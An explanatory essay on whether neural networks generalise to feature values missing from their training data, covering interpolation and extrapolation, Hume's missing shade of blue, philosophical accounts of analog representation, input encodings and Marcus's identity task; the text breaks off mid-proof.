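# Whether neural networks generalise to feature values absent from their training data, and how to test it

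## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network learns from examples, and when a property varies by amount, the examples usually cover only some of the possible values. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on pictures of circles with sixteen different radii, every whole number of pixels from 5 to 20. They then requested a circle with a radius of 12.5 pixels, which appeared in no training picture. Can a network draw such a circle correctly? If it can, does it compute the circle from some ordered representation of size, or assemble it from the circles it memorised?

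A network is in effect a very large adjustable formula. It consists of layers of simple units joined by links, and each link has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The network takes in numbers, each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's, and the last layer produces the output. The weights usually start random. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. These examples are the training data. For the circles, they were 10,000 pictures, 625 of each radius. The generators were diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps, guided by the requested radius. Nobody writes a rule for circles into such a network, so it takes experiments to find out what the trained weights compute.

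The first layers of these generators turn the radius 12.5 into a list of 384 numbers, which the later layers use to draw the circle. This list is an example of an internal code, the pattern of activity that represents an input in a network's inner layers. The readout is the later part of the network, which computes the output from the code. Where to divide the network into these two parts is partly a matter of convenience, but the division is useful because each part has to handle the new radius. To draw a correct circle at 12.5 pixels, the network needs a code that gives 12.5 a sensible place among the other radii and a readout that responds properly to a code that no training example ever produced.

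A graded quantity is a property that comes in ordered amounts, such as size, brightness, speed or number. Shape is not a graded quantity, because squares, hearts and ellipses have no natural order. For this reason, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) did not withhold any shapes from training in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. A feature value is one amount of a graded quantity, such as a radius of 12 pixels. A held-out value is a feature value that appears in no training example. A 12-pixel circle in an unfamiliar green may be a new picture, but its radius is not a held-out value if that radius appeared in training.

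### Interpolation, extrapolation and recombination

The request for 12.5 pixels requires interpolation, because this held-out value lies between training values. The gap width is the distance between the two neighbouring training values, 12 and 13, so here it is one pixel. A request for 25 pixels requires extrapolation, because 25 lies outside the range of the training values.

In recombination, every feature value appears in training, but some combinations of values do not. Suppose the training pictures include 8-pixel circles on the left and 14-pixel circles in the centre, but never an 8-pixel circle in the centre. Testing the network on that missing picture requires it to combine a familiar size with a familiar position. Sethi and colleagues ran such tests on pairs of properties. They made sure that each value appeared in at least one training combination, because otherwise the network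 might fail only because a value was new.

Researchers have made these distinctions for some years, with small variations. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018) used reasoning puzzles whose colours and sizes came from ordered lists. For interpolation, models were trained on the even-numbered entries and tested on the odd-numbered ones. For extrapolation, they were trained on the lower half of each list and tested on the upper half. Schott and colleagues removed values from the training data at regular intervals to test interpolation, and removed all values above a threshold to test extrapolation. To test recombination, which they call composition, they removed one corner of the grid of possible combinations.

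All of this has to be done deliberately, because the usual way of testing a network does none of it. Developers typically shuffle their data and set part of it aside for testing. If they set aside a fifth of the 10,000 circle pictures this way, roughly 125 pictures of each radius would land in the test set and 500 would stay in training, so every radius in the test set would also appear in training. The chance that shuffling would put all 625 pictures of any one radius in the test set is practically zero. With a finely measured quantity, such as the speed of cars on film, exact repeats are rarer, but in a large dataset most test values are still very close to a training value. The test is then technically one of interpolation, but the gaps are too narrow to show whether the network generalises to absent values.

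The datasets of Schott and colleagues hold one image for each combination of properties, so a random split leaves many combinations out of training. The missing combinations are scattered among the ones that remain, and every individual value very likely still appears in the training set. Schott and colleagues therefore use the random split as their baseline for ordinary performance. Holding out a whole corner of the space of combinations is a harder test because it removes near neighbours too.

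Some of the literature uses "interpolation" for whole inputs instead of single quantities. Balestriero and colleagues count an answer as interpolation only when the new input lies inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that encloses every training point. For a single number the hull is the range, so the two usages agree, but they differ for pictures. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a point with 12,288 coordinates, and 10,000 such points are too few to surround a typical new one, so nearly every request is extrapolation by the hull definition. In response to their argument, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) accepts the geometry but denies that it rules out interpolation in a more useful sense. When the question is about radius, the range that matters is the range of radii, and 12.5 lies inside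 it whether or not the picture lies inside the hull.

### Hume's missing shade of blue

The oldest well-known version of the question is about people. David Hume, the Scottish empiricist, raised it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and repeated it almost word for word in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume divided the contents of the mind into impressions, the perceptions one has while seeing or touching something, and ideas, the fainter versions that remain in memory and thought. A complex idea can be new through recombination. For example, Philosophy Level's *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue* explains that someone who has had impressions of gold and of mountains can imagine a golden mountain. A simple idea, such as one exact shade of a colour, cannot be new in this way because it must copy an impression of the same thing, a claim commentators call the copy principle.

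Hume then imagined a person who has been able to see for thirty years and has seen every shade of blue except one. Someone lays out all the other shades in order, from the deepest to the lightest. Hume says the person will notice a blank where two neighbouring shades differ more than neighbours do elsewhere. He thought the person could supply the missing shade from imagination alone, and expected few to disagree. He concluded that simple ideas do not always come from matching impressions, but called the case too singular to justify changing his general maxim.

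*Argument against the Thesis*, an outline of Hume's reasoning in numbered premises, labels the missing shade blue-227, between blue-226 and blue-228. Blue-227 is a held-out value, as in the circle example, and Hume claims that a person can interpolate it.

Critics have mostly felt that Hume dismissed this exception too easily. Nelson (1989), in *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue*, points out that Hume openly allows a simple idea with no corresponding impression, although he also states a maxim that excludes one. Johnson (1984), in *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue, Interpreted as Involving Habitual Spectra*, disputes the claim that the case is singular. Johnson argues that all simple ideas fall into series of resembling instances, so a person could reach any of them from its neighbours, just as Hume's observer reaches the shade of blue. Johnson even extends the series past the limits of human perception,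 to pitches that only bats and dogs can hear. That would be extrapolation, and one may well doubt that people can do it. Hume used the copy principle to test suspect notions such as substance, cause and the self, by asking which impression each one came from. If Johnson's argument holds, that test loses its force, because the mind can produce ideas that have no corresponding impression.

Johnson also considers two possible defences of Hume. One is that perhaps nobody could verify that the observer has the idea before seeing the shade, but Hume never made this argument and readily granted the exception. The other is that the shades may be only modes of one idea, blue, as Locke held. Hume had himself rejected this view, arguing that if neighbouring shades were not different ideas, a gradual series of them would make the two ends of the scale the same.

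In a more interesting defence, the observer notes the average step between neighbouring shades and adds one such step to the shade on the dark side of the gap. Johnson replies that this "explains the point without explaining it away": people may do exactly this, and the copy principle would still have its exception. *Critique of first argument against the thesis* suggests that the procedure is also limited, because Hume allows the mind to increase or decrease a quantity, which might turn a darker blue into a lighter one, but does not seem to allow it to interpolate between two different qualities such as blue and green.

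In Johnson's own reconstruction of Hume, colours have no order in themselves. Long experience gives the observer a "habitual spectrum", an ordered set of expectations about colours, and the observer generates the missing shade from that. Johnson thinks this is false of people. It implies that young children could not fill the gap, and Johnson knows of no evidence for that, though this objection rests more on plausibility than on a finding. It also implies that people with very different experience of colour would arrange the shades differently, but the cross-cultural studies Johnson cites found that speakers of different languages put colour samples in the same relative order. The account is more plausible for a neural network. *Hume's externalist gambit* finds Hume's associationism in the design of deep networks, whose links change their weights with experience. A network that starts from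 random weights has no ready-made representation of size, so any order in its internal codes for 12, 12.5 and 13 pixels must come from the form in which the radius enters the network, from the network's design or from training.

### Two explanations of a correct answer

Suppose a generator draws a good circle at 12.5 pixels. One explanation is that it has an analog code, an internal code whose states vary in step with the amounts they represent, so that similar amounts have similar codes. The code for 12.5 then falls between the codes for 12 and 13, and a readout that draws slightly larger circles as the code moves from the first towards the second will draw one of about the right size. Analog generalisation means giving correct answers at held-out values because a readout uses the order and spacing of an analog code. The observer who adds one average step to the neighbouring shade of blue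 does something similar.

The rival explanation is that the trained weights behave like a lookup table, even if no actual list is stored in them. A hard lookup table stores training values with their answers and returns the answer for the nearest stored value, so a request for a 12.5-pixel circle would return the 12-pixel or 13-pixel one. A soft lookup table returns an average of its stored answers, weighted by how close each stored value is to the requested one.

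Some researchers interpret their results as support for this second picture. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) describes a network that handled tricky unseen shapes perfectly but failed on more complex ones. The paper argues that the extra complexity would not have mattered if the network had learned the right procedure, whereas a network that compares inputs with known examples would fail in this way. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) examines a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4. The unseen digits 5 to 9 formed no distinct clusters in the features the network had learned, and the paper concludes that the network mainly memorises and interpolates within its training data.

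Neither result settles the question for graded quantities. The written forms of the digits are categories that do not lie on a scale. A failure outside the training range does not prove that a network uses a lookup table, because an analog code could preserve the order of the training values but stop varying beyond them.

Success is ambiguous too, especially where training values are close together. Sethi and colleagues accepted a circle if it overlapped the ideal one by at least 90%, which allows an error of about 5% in the radius. A generator that redrew its 12-pixel circle when asked for 12.5 would be 4% off and would pass. At 5.5 pixels it would fail, since 5 is 9% too small. Sethi and colleagues calculated that this nearest-value rule passes for about 70% of the in-between sizes. If the radii from 9 to 16 are removed from the training data, the nearest neighbours of 12.5 are 8 and 17.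 A hard lookup table then misses by 4.5 pixels, while a network with a good analog code may still get the size right. Soft lookup tables are harder to detect, because an average over two equally distant neighbours often falls near the correct value.

Two rules can agree closely throughout the training range but diverge outside it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with the sine wave and its degree-nine Taylor polynomial, which approximates it. Between −π and π, the curves are so close that a limited set of noisy measurements may not be enough to distinguish them. At π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 0.007, but at 2π, the sine is again 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9.

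The difference affects how much data a network needs and where people can trust it. With analog generalisation, a modest number of well-spaced training values might be enough to cover everything between them. If the network works as a lookup table, developers have to collect examples close to every value that users may ask for. It will give a wrong answer for a rare value with no close neighbour in the training data, even if it scored well on ordinary tests.

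## What makes an internal code analog

The states of an analog code vary with the amounts they represent. Philosophers have argued for decades about how closely the two must correspond, mostly using thermometers, clocks and maps as examples. The code might have to change whenever the amount does, or only sometimes. Equal changes in the amount might have to produce equal changes in the code, or it might be enough for the code to preserve the order of the amounts. The answers affect where a value held out of training can fall in the code.

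### Maley's definition

The philosopher Corey Maley, in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* (2026), defines an analog representation R of a quantity Q by three conditions. R must have some property P whose amount specifies the amount of Q. The amount of P must be a monotonic, order-preserving function of the amount of Q, so that P never falls as Q rises. The representation must also have a resolution, r. A change in P always reflects a change in Q, but Q has to change by more than r before P reflects it.

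Maley's example is a liquid thermometer in which Q is the temperature, from 0 to 100 °C, and P is the height of the column, from 0 to 100 cm. The column moves only in steps of 1 cm, so r is 1 °C. If it steps up at each whole degree, it stands at 23 cm both at 23.4 °C and at 23.6 °C. If it later stands at 24 cm, the temperature must have risen. The third clause is slightly too strong as worded, because a rise from 22.9 to 23.1 °C would also move this column. A change in Q larger than r always changes P, but a smaller one may not.

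A digital display, by contrast, replaces one pattern of lit segments with another when the temperature rises from 14 to 15 °C, and neither pattern is greater than the other. Maley makes the same comparison in *Structural and Analog Representation* with 73 and 74 degrees. A 74 cm column is taller than a 73 cm column, whereas "74" is just a different string of digits from "73".

David Lewis in 1971 and Maley in 2011 rejected the common view that analog means continuous, and the stepping thermometer shows why. The second hand of a watch may tick once a second, yet its angle still grows with the elapsed time. Some twentieth-century analog computers even used discontinuous circuit elements to represent discontinuous functions. Maley also discusses a spring scale, devised by Nirshberg and Shapiro, whose steps are made coarser until it moves only once, at 100 kg. Maley still counts this scale as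 analog, because finer steps could have shown more of the underlying weight.

The size of the steps matters for held-out values. Suppose a circle generator encoded radius with a resolution of one pixel. A request for 12.5 pixels would produce the same code as a request for 12 or for 13, so no readout could draw a different circle for it. Such a code meets Maley's definition, but the network would behave exactly like a hard lookup table.

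The function need not be linear either, and in some biological codes it does not even rise or fall steadily. Certain cells in the visual system fire fastest when an edge has one preferred angle, and tilting the edge 10° either way lowers their rate. Maley counts this as a simple case of analog representation, although the rate tracks the distance from the preferred angle, so it takes several cells with different preferred angles to distinguish a left tilt from a right tilt. Similarly, none of the 384 numbers in a generator's code has to rise steadily with the radius, because the order may lie in a pattern across many of them.

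### Homomorphism or isomorphism

A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves structure. Here the structure is order, so if temperature *a* is below temperature *b*, the height for *a* is never above the height for *b*. An isomorphism is a stricter kind of homomorphism in which temperatures and heights correspond one to one.

Lee, Myers and Rabin (2022), in *The Structure of Analog Representation*, treat isomorphism as a matter of degree. They measure how much of a system one must delete to make the rest isomorphic. In one example, 100 shades of red represent 100 population densities, with darker shades for higher densities, except that the two darkest shades are swapped. Deleting one shade and one density makes the rest isomorphic, so the system scores 0.99 out of 1.

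Maley considers isomorphism too strict a requirement. If temperature is continuous, the stepping thermometer's 101 heights represent infinitely many temperatures, so heights and temperatures cannot be matched one to one. Maley also points out that stopwatches of different resolutions measure the same thing, which would be impossible if each had to be isomorphic to what it measures.

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models* (2026), had relied on partial isomorphism, which leaves some items out but still requires the rest to pair off one to one. Mallory now concedes the point and accepts homomorphism, so that the definition allows redundancy, where two different codes represent the same thing. In Maley's thermometer, by contrast, many temperatures share one height. A network may give one radius several codes, depending on what else is in the picture. It may also give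 several close radii the same code, which, unlike redundancy, loses information about the radius.

### Why preserving order is cheap

The requirement to preserve order means little until someone specifies which order. Maley imagines assigning 12 cm to 0 °C, 44 cm to 1 °C and 5 cm to 2 °C, and then inventing a relation among heights in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5. The mapping preserves this invented order. Any assignment that gives each temperature its own height can be made to preserve order in this way, by ordering the heights according to the temperatures they represent. Lee and colleagues coin "schwarmer" for a similarly invented order of temperatures, in which 92 °C is schwarmer than 70 °C and 70 °C is schwarmer than 80 °C. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, traces this worry back at least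 to Newman in 1928.

It is easy to fall for this trick by accident with networks. The circle generators, for example, have codes for sixteen training radii in a space of 384 dimensions. Even if those codes were random points, they would almost certainly line up in order of radius, evenly spaced, along some direction, because there are far more dimensions than points. Finding such a direction afterwards is therefore weak evidence of an analog code. The code for a seventeenth radius that played no part in choosing the direction is better evidence, because nothing forces it to land in the right position.

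Maley solves this by counting only orders that already exist. Temperatures and heights are magnitudes, which means that of any two different temperatures, or any two different heights, one is greater. An analog thermometer represents lower temperatures by smaller heights. The scrambled thermometer is not analog because 44 cm is not less than 5 cm, whatever order one invents. Maley quotes the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, who describes analog representation as representation "of magnitudes, by magnitudes".

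Lee and colleagues find this too narrow. They argue that a photograph that represents hues by hues is surely analog, even though no hue is greater than another. They count any relation used in the rule by which a system assigns meanings. That would make the schwarmer thermometer analog again, and they offer two replies without choosing between them. One is to count only natural relations, much as Maley does. The other is to accept that the thermometer is analog, and to explain people's reluctance to call it analog by how humans happen to categorise things.

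Hue is a graded quantity, so it has an order by definition. It is harder to say which magnitudes in a network "exist already". Position along any direction in the space of codes is a magnitude, and a 384-dimensional space has infinitely many directions. The sensible candidates are the directions that affect the later layers, so it is hard to determine what order a network's code has without considering how the readout uses it.

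Another example from Lee and colleagues is even closer to the problem of memorisation. Someone assigns 100 temperatures to 100 heights one by one, at random, and by luck every height receives the temperature it would have on an ordinary thermometer. Lee and colleagues deny that this thermometer is analog, because its assignments come from a list rather than a rule. Maley's definition appears to count it as analog, since the order is intact. The two thermometers are indistinguishable on those 100 temperatures, but only the ordinary one has a height for a temperature outside the list. Testing a network on held-out values can similarly help show whether it has learned a rule or memorised a list.

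### Organised codes and what they do

Shea (2023), in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, approaches the question in terms of processing. Shea takes the term "organization" from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who illustrated it with Paul Revere's lanterns in the American Revolution. One lantern meant that the British army was coming by land, and two meant by sea. Shea calls this a nominal system because only agreement connected the number of lanterns with the message. If a lantern's brightness had signalled the size of the army, the system would have been organised, because similar signals would have carried similar messages. Shea adds that this similarity must result from one systematic function connecting all the signals with their meanings, not from coincidence.

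Animals use both kinds of code. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for eagles, snakes and leopards, and adding or removing one call would not affect the others. Honeybees signal the distance to nectar by the number of waggles in a dance, and a single mechanism in the watching bees turns waggles into flight distance. Suppose, as Shea does, that no bee had found nectar at 400 m while the system evolved. A bee that finds some there now and dances four waggles will still send the others to the right place. In this report's terms, 400 m is a held-out value. Shea makes a similar claim about the brain's representation of number, but only for new quantities within its overall range, which is a claim about interpolation.

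An organised code also takes fewer resources than a separate mechanism for every amount, and small errors do little harm, because a slightly wrong code represents a slightly wrong amount. Shea most wants to establish that organised codes can interact in useful ways. Suppose two neurons each represent a number of objects by their firing rates, and a third neuron fires at the sum of the two rates. If each number is a constant *k* times the rate, then *k*·*a* + *k*·*b* = *k*·(*a* + *b*), so the third neuron represents the total for any pair of numbers, including pairs that have never occurred. Shea contrasts this with an animal that has three unrelated detectors, for 3, 7 and 11 petals. Its codes work "like a look-up table" and don't help it represent 5 petals.

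Shea admits that real firing rates are probably not proportional to number but treats proportionality as a harmless simplification. It doesn't affect Shea's argument, but it matters for held-out values. Suppose the rate grew as the square root of the number. Larger numbers would still produce higher rates, but 9 and 16 objects would produce rates of 3 and 4. The third neuron would add these to get 7, which stands for 49 objects instead of 25. To give correct answers, an operation must fit the spacing of the code as well as its order.

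Shea thinks that codes in artificial networks are typically organised, but that later layers can make the organisation useless. For example, the later layers of a network that sorts pictures of clothing into ten kinds might respond only to which of ten regions a code falls in. Codes within a region would still differ by degrees, but the differences would not affect the output. The codes would then work as symbols, for which it matters only whether two are the same or different. Shea also allows for mixed cases, in which the region represents the kind of object and the position within the region represents its size.

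### Having an ordered code and using it

Philosophers also speak of structural representation. The standard example is a map, where the distance between two dots represents the distance between two towns. Maley mainly argues that structural and analog representation are the same kind of representation, and that a map is more complex than a thermometer only because it has more dimensions. The height of a thermometer's column varies over time, and the grey level of a photograph varies across two spatial dimensions, but in both cases one magnitude varies with the magnitude it represents. An array of thermometers spread over a region would make a heat map.

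Shea and Mallory distinguish analog from structural representations. They call a representation structural only if some operation uses the relations between codes. Bees never compare two dances, so the relation between a three-waggle and a four-waggle dance represents nothing, and Shea calls the dance merely organised. Place cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, each fire when an animal is in a particular place, and they also fire in chains when the animal is planning a route. The brain can select the shortest route by selecting the shortest chain, so here the link between two cells does represent the nearness of two places. Lee and colleagues agree with Shea on this point. They count a thermometer as analog but not structural, because people read it without comparing pairs of heights.

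Mallory applies the distinction to language models. An attention head, a component that relates the words of a text to one another, computes a dot product for pairs of codes by multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results. This makes the relation between two codes available to the rest of the network. Mallory finds no such operation in recurrent networks, an older design that compresses what it has read into a single running code. In Mallory's view, adding dimensions to a code does not make it structural, because a code can vary in many ways that no operation responds to.

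Maley replies to this general line of thought by separating representations from the computations that act on them. A wind gauge and the Norden bombsight, a wartime aiming device, both represent wind speed by an analog magnitude. The gauge does almost nothing with it, while the bombsight uses several thousand moving parts to calculate from it when to release a bomb. Maley does not think this difference in use is a reason to classify the two representations differently.

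Much of this dispute is about labels, and Maley grants that the choice of word matters little. Both sides accept that an ordered code may exist without being useful. Maley gives an example from the philosopher Marc Artiga: neighbouring cells in the visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, but this arrangement might be a by-product of saving energy and play no role in later processing.

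### What each view implies for held-out values

On Maley's definition, a network with an analog code for radius will give a radius of 12.5 pixels a code between those for 12 and 13, or the same code as one of them if the resolution is coarse. Similar codes make interpolation possible, but the readout determines whether the network interpolates when it draws a circle. The readout might divide the codes into sixteen regions, one for each training radius, and draw only those sixteen sizes.

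Suppose the readout does preserve order, so that a code further along never produces a smaller circle. The circle for 12.5 must then be between the 12-pixel and 13-pixel circles, so the error is at most half a pixel. If the radii from 9 to 16 are missing from training, order alone allows anything from 8 to 17 pixels, which is no better than a hard lookup table. To do better across a wide gap, the readout must also use the spacing, so that a code halfway across the gap produces a circle of about halfway size. Outside the training range, order guarantees even less. Maley's thermometer would stay at 100 cm at both 110 °C and 150 °C, which would still preserve order because the height would never fall as the temperature rose.

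Shea's organised processing comes closest to what analog generalisation requires, since it treats similar codes in similar ways under one rule. Analog generalisation doesn't need to meet the stricter condition for structural representation. A readout that draws a circle from a single code can respond to where that code lies without comparing it with another, as bees do with a dance. Comparison is needed for other tasks, such as judging how much larger one circle is than another. Hume's observer also needs it to notice that a shade of blue is missing.

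A soft lookup table that measures closeness by comparing codes uses the relations between them, as Mallory requires, but still only averages answers it has memorised. The distinction between analog and structural codes therefore does not match the distinction between computing an answer and looking it up.

Williams argues that a match between codes and the world counts only if the system uses it in a way that explains the system's success. Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2023 that activity in language models orders events by date, but Williams replies that this match might be a coincidence, or a side effect of some other structure with the same order. If a network does use the match, its success should depend on how good the match is, and experimenters can check this by altering the code and observing the output. In the circle example, if the code for a radius of 12.5 pixels lies nearer to the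 code for 13 than to the code for 12, a network that uses the order should draw a circle somewhat too large. A readout that picks the nearest stored radius would draw the 13-pixel circle until the code was moved past the midpoint between the codes for 12 and 13.

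## How the input encoding limits what can be learned

Before a network can form an internal code for an amount, its designers must choose how to present that amount to the input units. Any sensible scheme gives each value its own pattern of activity, but the choice of scheme determines which weights a held-out value will use and whether training ever adjusted them.

### Six ways to present a number

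The table shows 3, 4 and 5 in six common codes. In codes with seven units, the units stand for the numbers 1 to 7.

| Code | 3 | 4 | 5 | Pairs that overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per value (one-hot) | 0010000 | 0001000 | 0000100 | None |
| Binary digits | 011 | 100 | 101 | 3 and 5, 4 and 5, but not 3 and 4 |
| Thermometer | 1110000 | 1111000 | 1111100 | All |
| Overlapping tuned units | 0, ½, 1, ½, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, ½, 1, ½, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, ½, 1, ½, 0 | All, neighbours most |
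| Single number | 3 | 4 | 5 | All |
| Sinusoidal features | −0.31, 0.95 | −0.81, 0.59 | −1, 0 | All, neighbours most |

In a thermometer code, each unit switches on for its own value and every value above it, so larger values activate more units. A tuned unit responds most strongly to one value and more weakly to nearby values, like cells in the visual system that respond most strongly to edges at one angle. A single-number code uses one unit, whose activity is the value itself. Sinusoidal features are the cosine and sine of an angle that grows with the value, here by 36° per step. The angle repeats after ten steps, so 13 would have the same code as 3. Practical versions therefore add more pairs with other periods.

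Here, two codes overlap if their dot product is not zero. This definition is based on how training adjusts weights. Suppose a unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and its output for a training example is too high by *e*. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight by −η·*e*·*x*, where *x* is the activity of that weight's input and η is a small constant that sets the step size. This also changes the unit's output for any other code, by −η·*e* times the dot product of that code and the training example's code. If the dot product is zero, training on one value leaves the output for the other unchanged.

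### Marcus's identity task

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus built a well-known challenge on this fact. It starts with a learner who has seen 2 paired with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8, and must say what goes with 7. Most people would say 7, but a rule that copies even numbers and subtracts one from odd numbers fits the examples just as well and gives 6. On the number line, this is an easy case of interpolation, with a gap width of two.

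In the network version, five input units hold the binary digits of a number from 0 to 31, and five output units should reproduce them. Training uses the sixteen even numbers and testing uses the sixteen odd ones. Call the inputs *x*₁ to *x*₅, and let *w*ᵢⱼ be the weight from input *j* to output *i*. A binary number is even when its last digit is 0, so *x*₅ = 0 in every training example. The update to the weight from the last input to output *i* is

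Δ*w*ᵢ₅ = −η·*e*ᵢ·*x*₅ = 0,

whatever the error *e*ᵢ may be. All five weights that leave the last input therefore keep their random starting values.

The last output unit has a different problem. Its target is also 0 in every example, so training adjusts the weights from the other four inputs to keep the unit off.

If training runs to completion, each of the first four outputs has a weight of 1 from its own input and 0 from the other three trained inputs. When the network is then given an odd number, *x*₅ is 1. The last output equals *w*₅₅, which still has its initial value, and each of the other outputs is off by its untrained weight from *x*₅. If the untrained weights all started at zero, the network would turn 7 (00111) into 00110, which is 6, the same answer that the rule about subtracting one gives.

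Extra layers do not help. In a deeper network, the error signal reaches a first-layer unit through the later layers, but the update still contains the factor *x*₅. Penalising large weights, a common way to improve generalisation, does not help either, because the penalty shrinks the untrained weights towards zero and makes 6 even more likely. The network could represent the copying rule with *w*₅₅ = 1 and zeros for the other four untrained weights. But Marcus's claim is about learning, and he points out that theorems showing that networks can approximate any function don't answer it, because they concern what some network can represent.

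*Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) attributes the problem to spreading one quantity over several units. In a network with one linear input unit and one linear output unit, a connection weight of 1 copies every number and a connection weight of 2 doubles it. Training can only choose between rules that apply to all numbers, so such a network cannot learn an arbitrary list, such as the telephone number at each position in a phone book. Models of how children judge a balance beam have used both designs. One represents three weights on the left as an activity of 3.0 in a single unit, while another has a separate unit for each possible number of weights.

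### Held-out values whose neighbours trained their weights

With overlapping tuned units, by contrast, training on neighbouring values can adjust every weight that a held-out value uses. Suppose the training values include 3 and 5 but not 4. The code for 4 uses the units tuned to 3, 4 and 5. Inputs of 3 and 5 activate the units tuned to those values, and each also half-activates the unit tuned to 4, so training adjusts the weights of all three units.

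The table shows how much this helps by giving the outputs of a single linear unit trained to reproduce its input value. The unit's weights start at zero, and gradient descent runs until its output is correct for every training value. The tuned units have preferred values from 0 to 9, and the other codes have enough units or digits to represent 8. The table omits sinusoidal features because a single linear unit cannot recover the number from one pair of them.

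| Code | Answer for 4 after training on 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | Answer for 4 after training on 1, 2, 6, 7 | Answer for 8 after training on 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Binary digits | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Thermometer | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Overlapping tuned units | 4.2 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Single number | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Tuned units support interpolation only if they are broad enough to span the gap. Here they do well across the narrow gap but badly across the wide one. When 3, 4 and 5 are all missing, the unit tuned to 4 is inactive throughout training, and the output drops to 0.8, which is worse than the 2 or 6 that a hard lookup table would have returned.

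The thermometer code does not have this limit within the training range. If 3, 4 and 5 are missing from the training data, the units for 3, 4, 5 and 6 always switch on together during training, so they receive equal updates and share the rise from 2 to 6 equally. The network's answers therefore follow a straight line across the gap. The unit for 8, which is above the training range, has never been active, so the answer stays at 7.

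With binary digits, the network succeeds at 4 because training included both states of every digit. It only has to recombine familiar digits, which has nothing to do with order. The gap around 4 in the first column is as wide as the gap around 7 in Marcus's task, yet the network passes the test at 4 and fails the one at 7. A report that gives only the gap width would not explain the difference.

The network with the single-number encoding is correct everywhere in the table partly because the task is so easy. It only has to reproduce its input, a linear function that one weight can express. A nonlinear function would need more layers, and nothing in the encoding guarantees that they would extend the curve correctly beyond the training data.

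### Replies to Marcus

In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) ran the task on a plain linear network and on four modified versions. The plain network had a mean squared error of 0.99 on the odd numbers. All four modified versions achieved errors below 0.0001, but in very different ways.

One version encoded the digit 0 as an activity of 1 and the digit 1 as an activity of 0. The last input was then on throughout training, so the network learned a proper weight for it. For odd numbers that input was off, and so was the last output, which was now correct. Mitchell and colleagues call this symbol swap "at best a cheap hack". Another version required the weight matrix to be orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and right angles. Once four digits copy correctly, such a matrix can only send the fifth to itself or to its negative, and the network removed the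 minus sign by taking absolute values. Both tricks fail if more than one digit stays constant in training.

The third version was convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of its input, which is called weight sharing, so the same weight copies the first digit and the last. Its update is the sum of the contributions from all five positions, so the weight is still trained even though the last position contributes zero. This version also works for longer numbers.

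The fourth version converted the five binary digits into the number they stand for, which put 7 back between 6 and 8, and learned the copying rule on that number. Mitchell and colleagues think this is probably the only practically sensible solution, but admit that it avoids the difficulty Marcus had raised. In their geometric description of that difficulty, the even numbers fill a four-dimensional part of the five-dimensional input space, and the odd numbers are displaced from it at a right angle. If the training data never vary in some direction, they cannot by themselves determine how a network should respond to a change in that direction.

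Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, isolated the effect of weight sharing by comparing a fully connected network with a convolutional one, each with a single layer, over 100 training runs from random starting weights. Both copied all the even numbers correctly. The fully connected network copied odd numbers correctly 12% of the time, and the convolutional one 100% of the time. The 12% is presumably luck. An output above 0.5 counted as a 1, so an odd number came out right whenever *w*₅₅ started above 0.5 and the other untrained weights were too small to make their digits wrong. The convolutional network can compute only some of the functions that the fully connected one can, so its higher accuracy did not come from being able to compute more functions.

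A second experiment used sequences of syllables that followed the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga", or ABB, as in "ga ti ti". Each syllable had its own one-hot unit, and the test sequences contained only new syllables. A network without weight sharing in its first layer scored 45%, about the level of guessing. When the network applied the same weights to every syllable, it scored 100%.

Weight sharing works because the designers already know that the same rule applies at every position. Mitchell and Bowers argue that people depend on similar knowledge. If the digits were replaced with arbitrary symbols that differed from place to place, and their order were shuffled in the output, people too would have trouble guessing what an unseen symbol should become. This seems a fair reply to the charge that networks are uniquely limited, but it also implies that the copying rule came from the architecture,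 not the sixteen examples.

### When unseen values are interchangeable

The zero-update argument seems to be about silent units, which suggests an easy remedy: use codes in which every unit is always active. A proof by Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, shows why this is not enough. It refines earlier work by Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*

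A network is trained to rate two-letter words as good (1) if their letters are identical, as in AA, and bad (0) if they differ, as in AG. No training word contains Y or Z. Can the network correctly rate YY as good and YZ as bad?

Write *L*(*D*, *w*) for the rating that a network gives to word *w* after training on data *D*. Let τ be a transformation that swaps Y and Z in the second position of a word and changes nothing else, so that τ(YY) = YZ. The proof needs two conditions:

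- The data do not change under the swap: τ(*D*) = *D*. This holds because no training word contains Y or Z.
- The learning method treats swapped data as it treats the original: *L*(τ(*D*), τ(*w*)) = *L*(*D*, *w*).

It then takes one line: *L*(*D*, τ(*w*)) = *L*(τ(*D*), τ(*w*)) = *L*(*D*, *w*). The network gives YZ the same rating as YY.

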